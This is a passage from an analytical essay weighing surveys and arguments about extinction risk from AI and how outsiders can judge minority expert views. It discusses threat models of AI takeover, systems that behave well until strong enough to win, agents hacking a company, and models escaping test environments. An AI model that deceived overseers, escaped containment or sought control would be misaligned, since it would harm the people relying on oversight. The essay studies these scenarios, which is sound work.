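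This is compatible with 38% to 51% giving at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. A homeowner whose main worry is the mortgage may still buy fire insurance. Similarly, a researcher can put the long-run chance of extinction at 10% but name misinformation as her main worry because she is sure it is already happening, which places her in the 38% in one survey and the 97% in the other.

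If the two surveys had reached the same population, most of the 38% would have to be like her. Even if everyone who named existential risk also gave it at least 10%, they would make up only three of the 38 percentage points. The other 35 would be people who take the possibility seriously but worry more about something else.

Answers to another question from Grace and colleagues support this reading. They asked 1,345 respondents how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information ranked highest, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. Extinction was not on the list, and the closest scenario, in which a powerful AI system with badly set goals causes a catastrophe, ranked lower. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey by Bao and others, who classed 41% of 2,352 AI scientists as seeing both high risks and high benefits.

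The UCL question measures what a researcher thinks of first, while Grace and colleagues' questions measure how likely she thinks an outcome is once someone has raised it, so neither team's figure is a good answer to the other's question. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, written by the UCL team, answers the question in its title with "Our survey suggests not". That goes too far, because the team showed only that few researchers have extinction as their chief concern, and many could still be concerned about it.

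In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers which speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Only 5% chose "much slower" and another 30% "somewhat slower", while 39% wanted faster progress and 27% preferred the current speed. Support for a drastic slowdown was therefore rare among these researchers, though 70% thought society should give AI safety research a higher priority than it did.

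### Complaints about the surveys, and the replies

O'Donovan and colleagues think that the framing of Grace and colleagues' survey undermines its value. They object to treating researchers as if they had special insight into the future, and they argue that asking for the probability of extinction hides how varied and uncertain opinion is. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, disliked the perspective behind the questions, and that the machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven regretted taking part.

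Part of this criticism seems misplaced, because someone who divides 100% among five outcomes and gives some to both extremes has directly expressed uncertainty. Grace and colleagues also warn that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and that nobody should treat the answers as a reliable guide to what will happen. But the answers can still be good evidence of what researchers believe, which is what matters for deciding whether a view is rare.

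The complaint about framing is stronger, and some of the evidence for it comes from Grace and colleagues' own survey. They asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better than people, and asked others the same question about every occupation. The two should arrive at about the same time, but the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

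They also cite an experiment in which members of the public gave estimates of existential risk from AI that were nearly a million times lower if they first saw example odds of other unlikely events. Grace and colleagues reply that AI researchers are more used to numbers. They add that respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities, when they should have given lower ones if inexperience with small probabilities explained the high answers. This is a reasonable reply, but it doesn't rule out the effect, because nobody tested whether showing half of the AI researchers the example odds would change their answers.

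The 85% of contacted researchers who did not respond may have held different views. If none of them would have given at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, the true share among everyone contacted would be under 6%, instead of the 38% found among respondents. That assumption is extreme, and the surveyors tried to limit such bias by paying participants and revealing little about the content in the invitation. They also found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. Only about 10% of respondents said they had thought extensively about the social impact of smarter-than-human AI, so people with a strong prior interest in the issue did not dominate the survey.

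If non-response is a reason to reject Grace and colleagues' results, it is a stronger reason to reject those of the UCL survey. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6% for that survey, but this counts everyone who started it. They analysed answers from 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those they invited, and did not pay anyone to take part.

Some critics point to the AI Impacts survey's funding. It came from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support a lot of work on existential risk, and Scientific American stresses the connection to effective altruism. Funders and surveyors can influence which questions people get, but it is harder to see how they could have influenced the answers of 2,778 respondents, except through the wording. Anyone can check the wording, because Grace and colleagues have published the full set of questions along with the anonymised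 data.

The best way to check these results is to compare them with surveys in which other teams asked other questions. Grace and colleagues describe a 2022 survey in which 36% of 327 computational linguists agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. A 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers, with a question much like the one about five outcomes, found a median of 2% for the extremely bad outcome. Researchers in both surveys took the possibility seriously, but the typical estimate varies too much between surveys for the difference between 2% and 5% to be reliable.

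### Are sceptics uninformed?

Field surveyed 111 people for a 2025 paper on why experts disagree. The respondents rated nine statements. He looked at which answers tended to go together and found two clusters.

One of the two clusters of views is "AI as a controllable tool". People who agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own also tended to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated and that people can always turn AIs off. They wanted advanced AI sooner. The other cluster is "AI as an uncontrollable agent". Respondents who expected advanced AIs to develop drives towards self-preservation and control were more likely to think that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

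These are clusters of beliefs, and many people don't fit fully into either. Field linked two beliefs if the correlation between them was at least 0.25, and at that level one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other (0.25² = 0.0625). Among respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These add up to 120%, so at least 20% must have agreed with both. The two answers are compatible, because a person can think that a danger is exaggerated and also that somebody should be working on it.

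Field also asked how well people knew certain terms, including instrumental convergence, the idea that advanced AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek resources and try to stay switched on. In his summary, Field puts the share who had heard of the term at 21%, but this is probably wrong, because his detailed results show that 37% knew at least a little about it. The other 63% had either never heard of the term or only heard of it, so it is safer to say that more than three in five knew next to nothing about the idea under that name.

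The respondents who worried least also knew these terms least. Field suggests that people in AI safety should begin by explaining their basic concepts, which makes sense if ignorance keeps sceptics sceptical. But worry could instead lead people to read about topics such as scalable oversight. A survey that asks everyone only once can't distinguish between these explanations. Grace and colleagues found that people who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities, but this has the same two possible explanations.

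Other facts also suggest that researchers' doubts about the danger don't come simply from ignorance. Ng went looking for people who could explain the danger to him, and LeCun has argued about it in public for years. Familiarity with some of Field's terms also shows membership of a community more than understanding. "Coherent extrapolated volition", for example, is Yudkowsky's name for what humanity would want if it knew more and thought more clearly. A researcher could have excellent reasons for doubting that AI will escape control without having come across the term.

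A sceptic could also make the reverse argument, that the worried people are the ones who know too little about AI research. In Field's sample, the most worried people knew slightly less about empirical machine learning, the practical side of building AI systems. Field's explanation is that they care more about future superintelligent systems than about today's failures. In Grace and colleagues' survey, 55% of respondents thought that people's concerns about future AI risks were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research.

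Each explanation is probably true of some people, but Field's data don't show what share each accounts for. The data do justify asking someone who says "just turn it off" whether they know why others think a capable system would try to prevent being turned off.

The clusters may also disagree about the technology itself. In Field's survey, 27% of respondents agreed that existing machine-learning methods can produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists. Safety researchers tended to agree, while academics tended to disagree. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 AAAI members in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Researchers who expect current methods to fall short of AGI have less reason to read about how to control it.

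### Smaller groups of specialists

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 researchers, out of 182 invited, in August and September 2025. Eleven of the 25 worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine were in academia. The interviewers asked whether AI systems would automate AI research, what the risks were, and how companies and governments should respond.

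Twenty of the 25 researchers interviewed named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. That 80% can't be applied to researchers in general, because the interviewers sought out people who had published on self-improving AI or attended workshops on it, and found ten of the 25 through personal networks and recommendations. The disagreements within the group are more informative. Researchers at the companies took explosive growth more seriously than academics did, even though all of them had thought about the subject. The company researchers may know more about what is coming, or they may have joined because they already believed in explosive growth.

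Good's intelligence explosion, which the AAAI panel doubted in 2009, is no longer a fringe idea. Grace and colleagues asked researchers about the argument that a feedback loop of AI improving AI could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent thought there was about an even chance that the argument was broadly correct.

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which each expert rates the risks anonymously, sees the others' ratings and reasons, and can then revise. Over three rounds, the experts estimated how severe the harm from 24 kinds of AI risk would be in the next five years. They put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% or more for 18 of the 24, assuming organisations and governments carried on as they were.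 The highest estimate was 21.5%, for dangerous AI capabilities.

These estimates cover "catastrophic" outcomes, not only extinction. "Catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something intangible such as democracy. A very expensive cyberattack could qualify without killing anyone. The figures are also means, so a few very worried experts can raise them. Because the method encourages people to learn from each other and revise their answers, it is better suited to finding where a panel agrees than to measuring how rare an opinion was at the start.

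For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and successful forecasters between 19 May and 10 June 2026. It asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than 10% of the people alive within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance at 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and at 10% if it progresses rapidly, to the point of matching or surpassing the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

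A forecaster who accepted both numbers, and thought the two scenarios equally likely and the only ones possible, would estimate the risk at 6%. Another who was sure that progress would be slow would say 2%. They would disagree only about how fast AI will improve, though their estimates would make them appear to disagree about how dangerous it is. Such a catastrophe need not mean extinction, since 90% of humanity could survive it.

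### Disagreement within the safety community

Survey results depend heavily on who is asked. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes forecasters who made predictions about AI in 2025, many of them junior AI professionals. Three-quarters of the forecasters gave more than a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, about twice the share among the researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed.

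In February 2026, the organisers of a closed summit for leaders in existential risk and AI safety asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 people who agreed to have their answers published, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The question covered every cause, not only AI. The organisers had also chosen the guests, so these figures can't represent everyone who works on safety.

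Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, so no one in the room was more optimistic than the median author surveyed by Grace and colleagues. Only nine of the 59 answers were 70% or more. Near-certain doom was therefore a minority view there too, though a different choice of guests could have changed that.

Attendees also disagreed about priorities. Nearly three-quarters wanted more resources devoted to preventing people from using AI to seize power. Attendees overall leaned very slightly towards devoting fewer resources to preventing takeover by misaligned AI, the danger that most outsiders associate with the field. This leaning came mostly from those who expected AGI later.

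The safety non-profit FAR AI found similar divisions in 2024, when it interviewed 17 safety experts for *Big Picture AI Safety*. The experts disagreed about their own movement's mistakes. Some thought it had relied too much on theoretical arguments or put people off with extreme views. Others criticized it for supporting the leading AI companies, and some thought calling for a pause had been a mistake. Seventeen people are too few for meaningful percentages, but their answers show that members of the safety community can reject much of what outsiders think it believes.

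### Opinions from before the events of 2026

All of these surveys and interviews ended by 10 June 2026. The answers Grace and colleagues collected are three years old, and those O'Donovan and colleagues collected are more than two. They all predate Coxon's resignation in September and *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed in July. In it, they ask the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatures show that many people inside the companies want that option, but not what share of their colleagues do.

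Researchers may now expect AI to have a larger impact without being more worried about it. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that its panel raised its expectations of AI's impact in the nine months before the spring of 2026, but a larger impact need not be a worse one. In the last comparable period, between Grace and colleagues' surveys in the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023, ChatGPT came out, Hinton left Google and hundreds of experts signed a statement about extinction. Researchers brought forward their forecast for machines that beat people at every task by thirteen years, yet the share who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%.

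## How can a minority view worth hearing be told from one that is not?

The surveys show which views are rare among researchers, but a rare view can be right. Someone with limited time has to decide which rare views to take seriously, usually without being able to check the technical arguments. A warning that is probably wrong still deserves a hearing if a 5% chance that it is correct would change what people ought to do.

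### Five kinds of evidence about experts

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a novice can choose between two experts who contradict each other. He lists five kinds of evidence: the arguments the experts give, agreement from other experts, and the two experts' credentials, interests and biases, and track records.

A novice usually can't tell whether the technical premises of an argument are true. Goldman suggests judging how the experts respond to each other instead. If one expert keeps rebutting the other's points and gets no reply, she probably knows more. He admits that quickness and polish can mislead. In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, Levy (2024) thinks well-prepared debaters will outshine genuine experts every time unless the experts are skilled debaters too. This is a problem for judging debates about AI risk, because Yudkowsky has argued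 about the subject for two decades and a typical machine-learning researcher has hardly argued about it. The researcher could lose the exchange and still be right.

Credentials are useful only if they certify the relevant skill. A doctorate in machine learning shows that someone can build and test AI systems, not that they can forecast what much more capable systems will do. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, cites evidence that experts' judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than those of novices, or even than chance. That can't hold for every kind of expert, since astronomers predict eclipses very well. But estimating the probability of extinction is much closer to the uncertain judgements Mizrahi has in mind than to predicting an eclipse, so a Turing Award adds less weight to Hinton's or LeCun's estimate than it seems to.

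As evidence that interests can bias experts, Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A novice can use such evidence when only one of two experts has something to gain, but in the dispute about AI each side accuses the other of ulterior motives.

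Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. Only an expert can say today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day can see whether it happens. A novice who has seen several such predictions come true can infer that the forecaster knows something, without understanding how. This test is especially poorly suited to predictions of extinction, because nobody will be left to check one that comes true, and every year of survival is compatible with a later catastrophe. People who predict extinction therefore have to build a track record from smaller predictions that can be checked earlier.

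Levy's broader objection is that people can use these criteria only to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts climate scientists sees their agreement as evidence, while someone who distrusts them sees groupthink, and neither can settle the matter without a good deal of expertise. Levy wants people to stop trying to solve the novice's problem and to promote better-placed trust instead. He does not conclude that no source can be trusted, a view that the Reuters Institute (2026), in a paper for journalists, calls epistemic nihilism. His objection is convincing against using the criteria to decide which side is right. It is weaker if the question is only whom to listen to, because a mistake there may waste no more than an afternoon's reading.

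### When ten endorsements count as one

Suppose someone gives a claim a 1% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 99, and then learns that ten experts endorse it. Each expert is three times as likely to endorse the claim if it is true as if it is false. That figure of 3 is the likelihood ratio, and for each independent endorsement the listener should multiply the odds by it:

(1/99) × 3¹⁰ = 59,049/99 ≈ 596

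Odds of 596 to 1 mean a probability of about 99.8%. But if all ten experts are repeating one argument that none of them has checked, the listener should multiply the odds by 3 only once, which gives 3 to 99, or a probability of about 3%.

Goldman proves the general point with the same kind of calculation. Suppose that expert X already believes a hypothesis H, and the novice learns that expert Y believes it too. Y's opinion multiplies the odds by

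P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false)

If Y is a blind follower of X, both probabilities are 1 and her agreement adds nothing. It also adds nothing if she goes along with X 80% of the time whether or not H is true, because the ratio is still 1. Her agreement counts only if she would have been less likely to agree with X if H were false. For example, she might have run her own experiment, or looked for flaws in X's reasons that X had missed and found none that held up.

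Signatures on an open letter lie between these extremes. The signatories have usually read the same arguments, many know one another, and the later ones can see who has already signed. But a researcher with a reputation to lose would probably refuse to sign something she found absurd. Suppose the first signature has a ratio of 3, and each of the other nine people has a 60% chance of signing if the claim is true and a 50% chance if it is false. Each of their signatures then has a ratio of only 1.2.

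An open letter also leaves out everyone who declined to sign. If each independent expert has a 30% chance of endorsing a true claim and a 10% chance of endorsing a false one, an endorsement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 3. A refusal multiplies them by 70/90, or about 0.78, so forty refusals almost cancel ten endorsements.

| What the ten endorsements consist of | Combined ratio | Probability, starting from 1% |
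|---|---|---|
| Ten independent judgements | 59,049 | 99.8% |
| One judgement and nine partly dependent ones | 15.5 | 14% |
| One shared argument | 3 | 3% |
| Ten independent judgements, with forty refusals | 2.5 | 2.5% |

These ratios are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for the 2023 extinction statement. Hinton's signature probably deserves more weight than most, because he had spent his career on neural networks and had long thought the danger was distant. The signatures of people he persuaded deserve less, unless they checked his reasons.

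The same discount applies to the other side. If Krueger is right that researchers were unworried mainly for cultural reasons, the "large, quiet majority" that Manning described may add little to the judgement of the few sceptics who have examined the arguments. Levy would warn that outsiders can't easily tell how much dependence is too much. A biologist, for example, rightly accepts much of evolutionary theory on trust. So the calculation is more useful as a warning against counting names than as a way to estimate a probability.

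### Judging the community as well as the dissenter

How much a view's small following should count against it also depends on how its opponents treat criticism. The philosopher of science Helen Longino proposed four conditions under which criticism improves a community's knowledge. The community needs recognised places to publish criticism, members who change their beliefs in response to it, shared standards that critics can appeal to, and enough equality that status alone doesn't decide who is right.

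AI research in 2009 met these conditions only in part. The AAAI panel discussed loss of control, but it planned to reassure the public before anyone had done the research that it recommended. Members of the safety community criticise each other quickly and in public, but an outsider who doesn't know their vocabulary may struggle to get a serious answer. A dissenter's lack of support is poor evidence against her when her critics have had little reason or opportunity to engage with her view, although this doesn't show that she is right.

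Other philosophers have asked when dissent does harm. Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner, writing in 2015 about attacks on climate science, argued that dissent harms the growth of knowledge if four conditions hold together:

- Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis under attack would probably have severe consequences.
- The dissenters' research violates established standards.
- The dissenters are less willing to accept risks to producers, such as the cost of needless regulation, than risks to the public.
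- The two kinds of risk fall largely on different people.

Their worry was that scientists spend their time answering baseless objections, or avoid a subject to escape attack.

These conditions don't transfer well to AI. The second assumes established standards, but none exist for estimating the probability of extinction. The third makes the test one-sided. A company-funded sceptic could meet it, but someone who wants to halt AI development puts risks to the public first, so she never could, however poor her reasoning.

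Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann object that nobody can apply such conditions reliably, even in better-established fields. Researchers disagree about what the standards are, judgements of severity depend on values, and the people who decide that a dissenter has broken the rules may be the ones she is criticising. Trying to suppress bad dissent can therefore scare off good dissent. In 2010, for example, an AI researcher could have truthfully said that Yudkowsky had published little in peer-reviewed journals, and used that as a reason to ignore the whole subject of AI risk.

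### Defer to the experts, or judge for yourself?

Even a person who has studied the arguments has to decide how much weight to give her own conclusion. Gregory Lewis, a doctor and a writer in the effective altruism movement, defended deference in his 2017 essay *In Defence of Epistemic Modesty*. He distinguishes the view a person reaches by her own reasoning from the view she should hold after taking other people's opinions into account. He argues that if two equally able and informed people disagree, neither has a reason to favour an opinion just because it is hers. In his view, she should count her own opinion as one among many and adopt roughly what the relevant experts think. Hinton makes a similar distinction when he gives one estimate that allows for other researchers' opinions and another that doesn't.

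In his book *Inadequate Equilibria*, which came out within weeks of Lewis's essay, Yudkowsky argued against making modesty a general rule. He thinks experts are reliable where someone gains by correcting their mistakes. It is hard to beat the stock market because anyone who spots a wrong price can make money from it until the price changes. Yudkowsky thought the Bank of Japan's monetary policy was much too tight, but nobody could profit in this way from correcting it, and the officials in charge lost nothing by being wrong. In his view, an outsider may reasonably disagree with experts if she can explain why they would have left the error in place.

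But almost every crank has such an explanation. Yudkowsky advises people to run experiments, place bets and admit their mistakes, so that they learn how often they beat the experts. This is good advice for monetary policy, but for extinction it has the same problem as relying on track records.

One difficulty with Lewis's approach is that someone has to choose the experts. A modest person will say about 5% if she defers to the AI authors surveyed by Grace and colleagues, but 25%, for all causes combined, if she defers to the people at the February 2026 safety summit. Deference doesn't settle which estimate is better, but it does count against both extremes, since neither group's typical answer is near 0% or 99%.

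If every expert reported the average of the others' opinions, the independent judgments that make such an average useful would also be lost, and a listener would learn no more from ten experts than from one. Hinton avoids this by giving both his own estimate and one adjusted for others' opinions.

### An outsider assesses the Singularity Institute

Holden Karnofsky had to make this kind of judgement when advising donors. He had co-founded GiveWell, which looks for charities with strong evidence that their work helps, and people kept asking him about the Singularity Institute, the small non-profit where Yudkowsky worked on AI risk. In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), he called the risks and benefits of AI enormous and thought it a shame that many people laughed off the subject. But he did not think donating to the institute was a good use of money.

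In the comments on that post he gave a reason that also works as a criterion. Most arguments for focusing on existential risk sounded to him as though they would be just as good whatever the facts about the world, the proposed project or the people running it. He also objected to what people in this debate call "Pascal's mugging", which is betting on a story with no evidence behind it merely because the stakes would be huge if it were true. He was willing to act on low probabilities, and would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he had good reason to trust the figure.

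Two years later he published a full assessment, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012), on LessWrong, where the institute's supporters would see it. Dario Amodei was among the people he thanked for commenting on a draft. Karnofsky had three main objections to the institute's case:

- Its plan was to design a superintelligent AI with safe goals. Even if a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the design, he put the chance of disaster above 90% once someone switched it on, because complex plans usually fail without trial and error.
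- It had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. Google Maps works out a route and displays it, but does not drive the car. Karnofsky thought that advanced AI could work the same way, and would be much safer if it did.
- Its scenario depended on many specific assumptions. He saw a chance of over 90% that its distinction between "friendly" and "unfriendly" goals would turn out to be irrelevant or meaningless.

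He also doubted the organisation. It had few impressive endorsements, and its supporters seemed to believe they were unusually rational, though their achievements didn't show it. In 2009 it lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of that year's budget. These are good reasons not to donate to a charity, but the theft has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

Karnofsky explained how to change his mind, which few critics on either side do. He promised to read up to 50,000 words of official reply. He also said his view would shift somewhat if two of the institute's famous backers, Peter Thiel and Ray Kurzweil, clearly stated their support for its arguments.

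The institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, agreed that the complaints were either correct, especially about past competence, or incorrect but not yet clearly answered in writing. Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, responded to the second objection. He argued that if a tool recommends a DNA sequence as a cure for cancer, people may be unable to verify the recommendation and have to take it on faith. If the tool is also required to give explanations that people accept, it may select them for their effect on the reader. He pointed out that a lot of software, such as high-frequency trading programs, already acts without human approval. He did not think it negligent to have left out this solution, since well-known AI researchers had proposed many other "obvious" ones.

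In September 2016 Karnofsky, who was by then running Open Philanthropy, announced in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016) that he had been wrong about a good deal of this. He gave his reasons at length in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. His main mistake had been to assume that any important topic has experts, and that the experts on this one must have strong counterarguments but weren't bothering to reply. The distinction between tools and agents was his best guess at what those counterarguments were.

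After moving to San Francisco in 2013, Karnofsky met more people who worked on machine learning. He gathered that many of their colleagues were uninterested in the risks or afraid of appearing unserious, and had no definite reasons for dismissing the risks. When Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, he expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead, Russell agreed with its central concern, the published criticisms seemed weak, and none of the critics used the argument about tools. Reports from the 2015 Puerto Rico conference convinced him that the hidden counterarguments did not exist. He concluded that no academic field was "the locus of relevant expertise".

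He had also learned more about reinforcement learning, which seemed to make agents easier to build than tools. For a while, his prediction about tools did better than he had expected in 2016, because the first popular chatbots mostly displayed text for people to use or ignore. But by 2026 companies were deploying agents widely enough for one company's agents to hack another company.

Karnofsky retracted some of his views, but he still thought that trial and error was valuable and that many people in effective altruism underrated it. He credited the institute with fixing some of the faults he had criticised, but never said that its original plan would have worked. His first objection, that an all-powerful AI would probably bring disaster however carefully people had designed its goals, is close to what Yudkowsky argues now.

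A sceptic could attribute Karnofsky's change of mind to his friends. He was sharing a house with Nick Beckstead, who had close ties to the community Karnofsky was assessing, and he accepted that his social circle had played a minor part. According to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* (2025), he later joined Anthropic and believes humanity is handling the arrival of AGI about as badly as possible. So his change of mind isn't fully independent evidence that the worry is justified. His account of the missing counterarguments is more useful, because others can check it against what AI researchers had published by then.

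### Trying the criteria on AI risk in 2010

We can test the criteria against the past by asking whether they would have picked out a subject that leading researchers later decided was worth studying. Nobody yet knows whether AI will cause a catastrophe, so this test can't establish that the early warnings were correct.

| Criterion | What a careful outsider could have found in 2010 | For or against a hearing |
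|---|---|---|
| Arguments | A stated mechanism going back to Good, often vaguely argued, and few detailed rebuttals | For |
| Agreement | A sceptical AAAI panel and very few prominent supporters | Against |
| Credentials | Bostrom had a post at Oxford, but Yudkowsky was self-taught and no field certified the relevant skill | Weakly against |
| Interests | The institute wanted donations, and AI researchers wanted to avoid more hype | Neither |
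| Track record | No tested forecasts, and an institute that thought it might build AGI itself | Against |
| Independence | Many researchers who shared their colleagues' doubts without having studied the arguments | For |
| Openness to criticism | Few places to argue the point, and little response from the field | For |

Anyone who simply counted how many of Goldman's five criteria were met would have dismissed the subject. A few experts did agree with Yudkowsky. In a conversation published by GiveWell (2011), the programmer Jaan Tallinn, a supporter of the institute, quoted Moshe Looks, Google's lead AGI developer. Looks had told a conference in Oxford that AI developers should listen to Yudkowsky even if it was annoying to admit he was right. But a novice could have found one or two such supporters for many bad ideas.

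The last two rows of the table don't solve the problem, because any crank can complain that the experts are copying each other and won't listen. A comparison with another warning from about that time is more helpful. In 2008 some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a new particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. They too had a mechanism, little expert support and no track record. Physicists replied that cosmic rays had been hitting the Earth and other bodies at higher energies for billions of years without destroying them.

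Nobody answered the worry about AI as specifically as physicists answered the one about black holes, and the AAAI panel said little in reply except that progress was gradual. A novice couldn't have judged the physics of black holes or the future of AI, but she could have asked the majority in each field for its best reply and noticed that only the physicists had a specific one. Karnofsky eventually asked for the best reply to the worry about AI, and this changed his mind after the number of endorsements had failed to. The test doesn't give the probability that a minority view is right, though, and a claim can be false even if nobody has rebutted it well.

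### Near-certain doom and near-zero risk under the same questions

Four questions can help judge whether a minority view on AI risk is worth hearing. What mechanism would produce the predicted outcome? What would change the holder's mind? How accurate have the holder's past predictions been? How does the holder answer the best objection?

Both extremes pass the first question. Yudkowsky gives the familiar mechanism, in which an AI system has unintended goals and is too capable for people to correct. LeCun thinks that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate, and that engineers will give AI systems objectives and guardrails and improve them step by step, as they did with jet engines.

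Splitting the argument into steps can show where such people disagree. Yudkowsky gave the economist Bryan Caplan a list of statements and asked which he denied. Caplan (2016) responded to each, and on the first he agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice".

Splitting the argument into steps also shows how much confidence an extreme estimate requires. If doom needs five steps, each 90% likely once the earlier ones have happened, its probability is 0.9⁵, or 59%. To reach 99%, each step has to be about 99.8% likely. Yudkowsky can answer that there are many routes to disaster, so blocking one isn't enough, but then he has to show that people would leave at least one open. At the other extreme, someone who gives 0.01% has to think that the five steps are only about 16% likely on average, or that one of them is almost impossible. Sceptics who accept most of the steps, as many do, should be able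 to name the one they find so unlikely.

A good example of saying in advance what would count against a view comes from four sceptics, three of them at universities in Montreal and one at Google. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, their reply in *Noema* magazine to the 2023 extinction statement, call extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely, though not impossible. They reason that AI depends on people for its electricity, chips and repairs, so a superintelligent system would want to keep them alive. They then list checkpoints at which the danger would become more credible or people could step in:

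- Machines run the whole economy that AI depends on, from mining and shipping to power plants and chip factories.
- Governments build autonomous weapons capable of mass destruction or biological warfare.
- AI's infrastructure and energy use expand, which requires people to approve and build data centres.

The first checkpoint is the most informative, because some of the sceptics' opponents expect to pass it. In the "AI 2027" scenario that Pinker criticised, the AI builds a large robot economy before it kills anyone. The two sides therefore agree on a warning sign, but disagree about whether people would notice it and still be able to stop. Richards and colleagues assume that each big step towards automation gives people a chance to intervene. That is true in principle, but companies will profit from each step and so have a reason to continue.

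All three checkpoints on their list concern physical things, so none covers a system that gets out of its test environment, as some did in 2026. To keep a superintelligence from manipulating people into helping it, they propose teaching people about AI and building better tools against deception. That may work against today's scams, but it's hard to see why it would work against something much better at persuasion than any human.

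The claim that doom is nearly certain is harder to test in this way. Yudkowsky expects a sufficiently capable system to behave well until it is strong enough to win, so good behaviour is only weak evidence of safety, but it is still evidence. Suppose someone thinks that models had an 80% chance of escaping from a test environment by now if doom is coming, and a 40% chance if it isn't. An escape should double her odds of doom, and the absence of one should have cut them to a third (20/60). She can count the escapes of 2026 as evidence for her view only if she would have counted years without escapes as evidence against it. Better evidence would come from methods that let developers read a system's goals from its internal workings and correctly predict what it does in new situations.

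LeCun should give a similar answer. He blames leaky sandboxes, so he should become more worried if a system breaks out of a well-built one against its instructions.

Both sides have a mixed record of predictions. According to Karnofsky, the institute's staff took seriously the possibility that they would build AGI themselves, well ahead of everyone else, which did not happen. Yudkowsky did better in early 2022, when he and Christiano recorded forecasts on whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky gave it more than 16% and Christiano less than 8%, and it happened in 2025. That favours Yudkowsky by a modest ratio of about two, and the question was about the speed of progress, not control.

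LeCun was right to keep working on neural networks when many colleagues had given up on them, and that was a much more important judgment. But in a podcast interview in January 2022, he said that a model trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Chatbots were soon answering such questions correctly. None of these predictions is about extinction, so they are better evidence of how well each man understands AI progress than of whether he is right about doom.

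The best critics of each side raise nearly the same issue, whether lessons from weaker AI systems will apply to stronger ones. The objection to near-certainty of catastrophe is that people will see smaller failures first and learn from them. Many safety researchers hold this view, and their disagreement with Yudkowsky carries some weight because they share his concern and know his arguments well. Astral Codex Ten describes a field that reports slow but encouraging progress, while Yudkowsky insists that its clever solutions will fail. He argues that methods that work on weak systems may fail on the first one strong enough to take over, and that nobody would get a second attempt.

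The objection to the claim that the risk is near zero is that engineers made jet engines safe by learning from crashes, and they could do so only because a crash doesn't kill everyone. A defender can answer that AI's abilities will grow gradually, so early failures will be small enough to survive and similar enough to later ones to teach something. Both disputes therefore depend largely on whether what works on weaker AI systems will keep working on stronger ones. Researchers can test part of this now by developing a control method on one generation of models and checking whether it works on the next. They can't yet test it on systems more capable than any human.

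## Does it matter why someone holds or promotes a view?

Few people can check whether a control method that works on today's AI systems will work on much stronger ones. It is quicker to ask what the person making the claim stands to gain, and people on every side of this debate do this. Critics accuse worried researchers of advertising a product, serving an ideology or pleasing a donor, and they accuse sceptics of protecting an industry.

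### Do extinction warnings sell AI?

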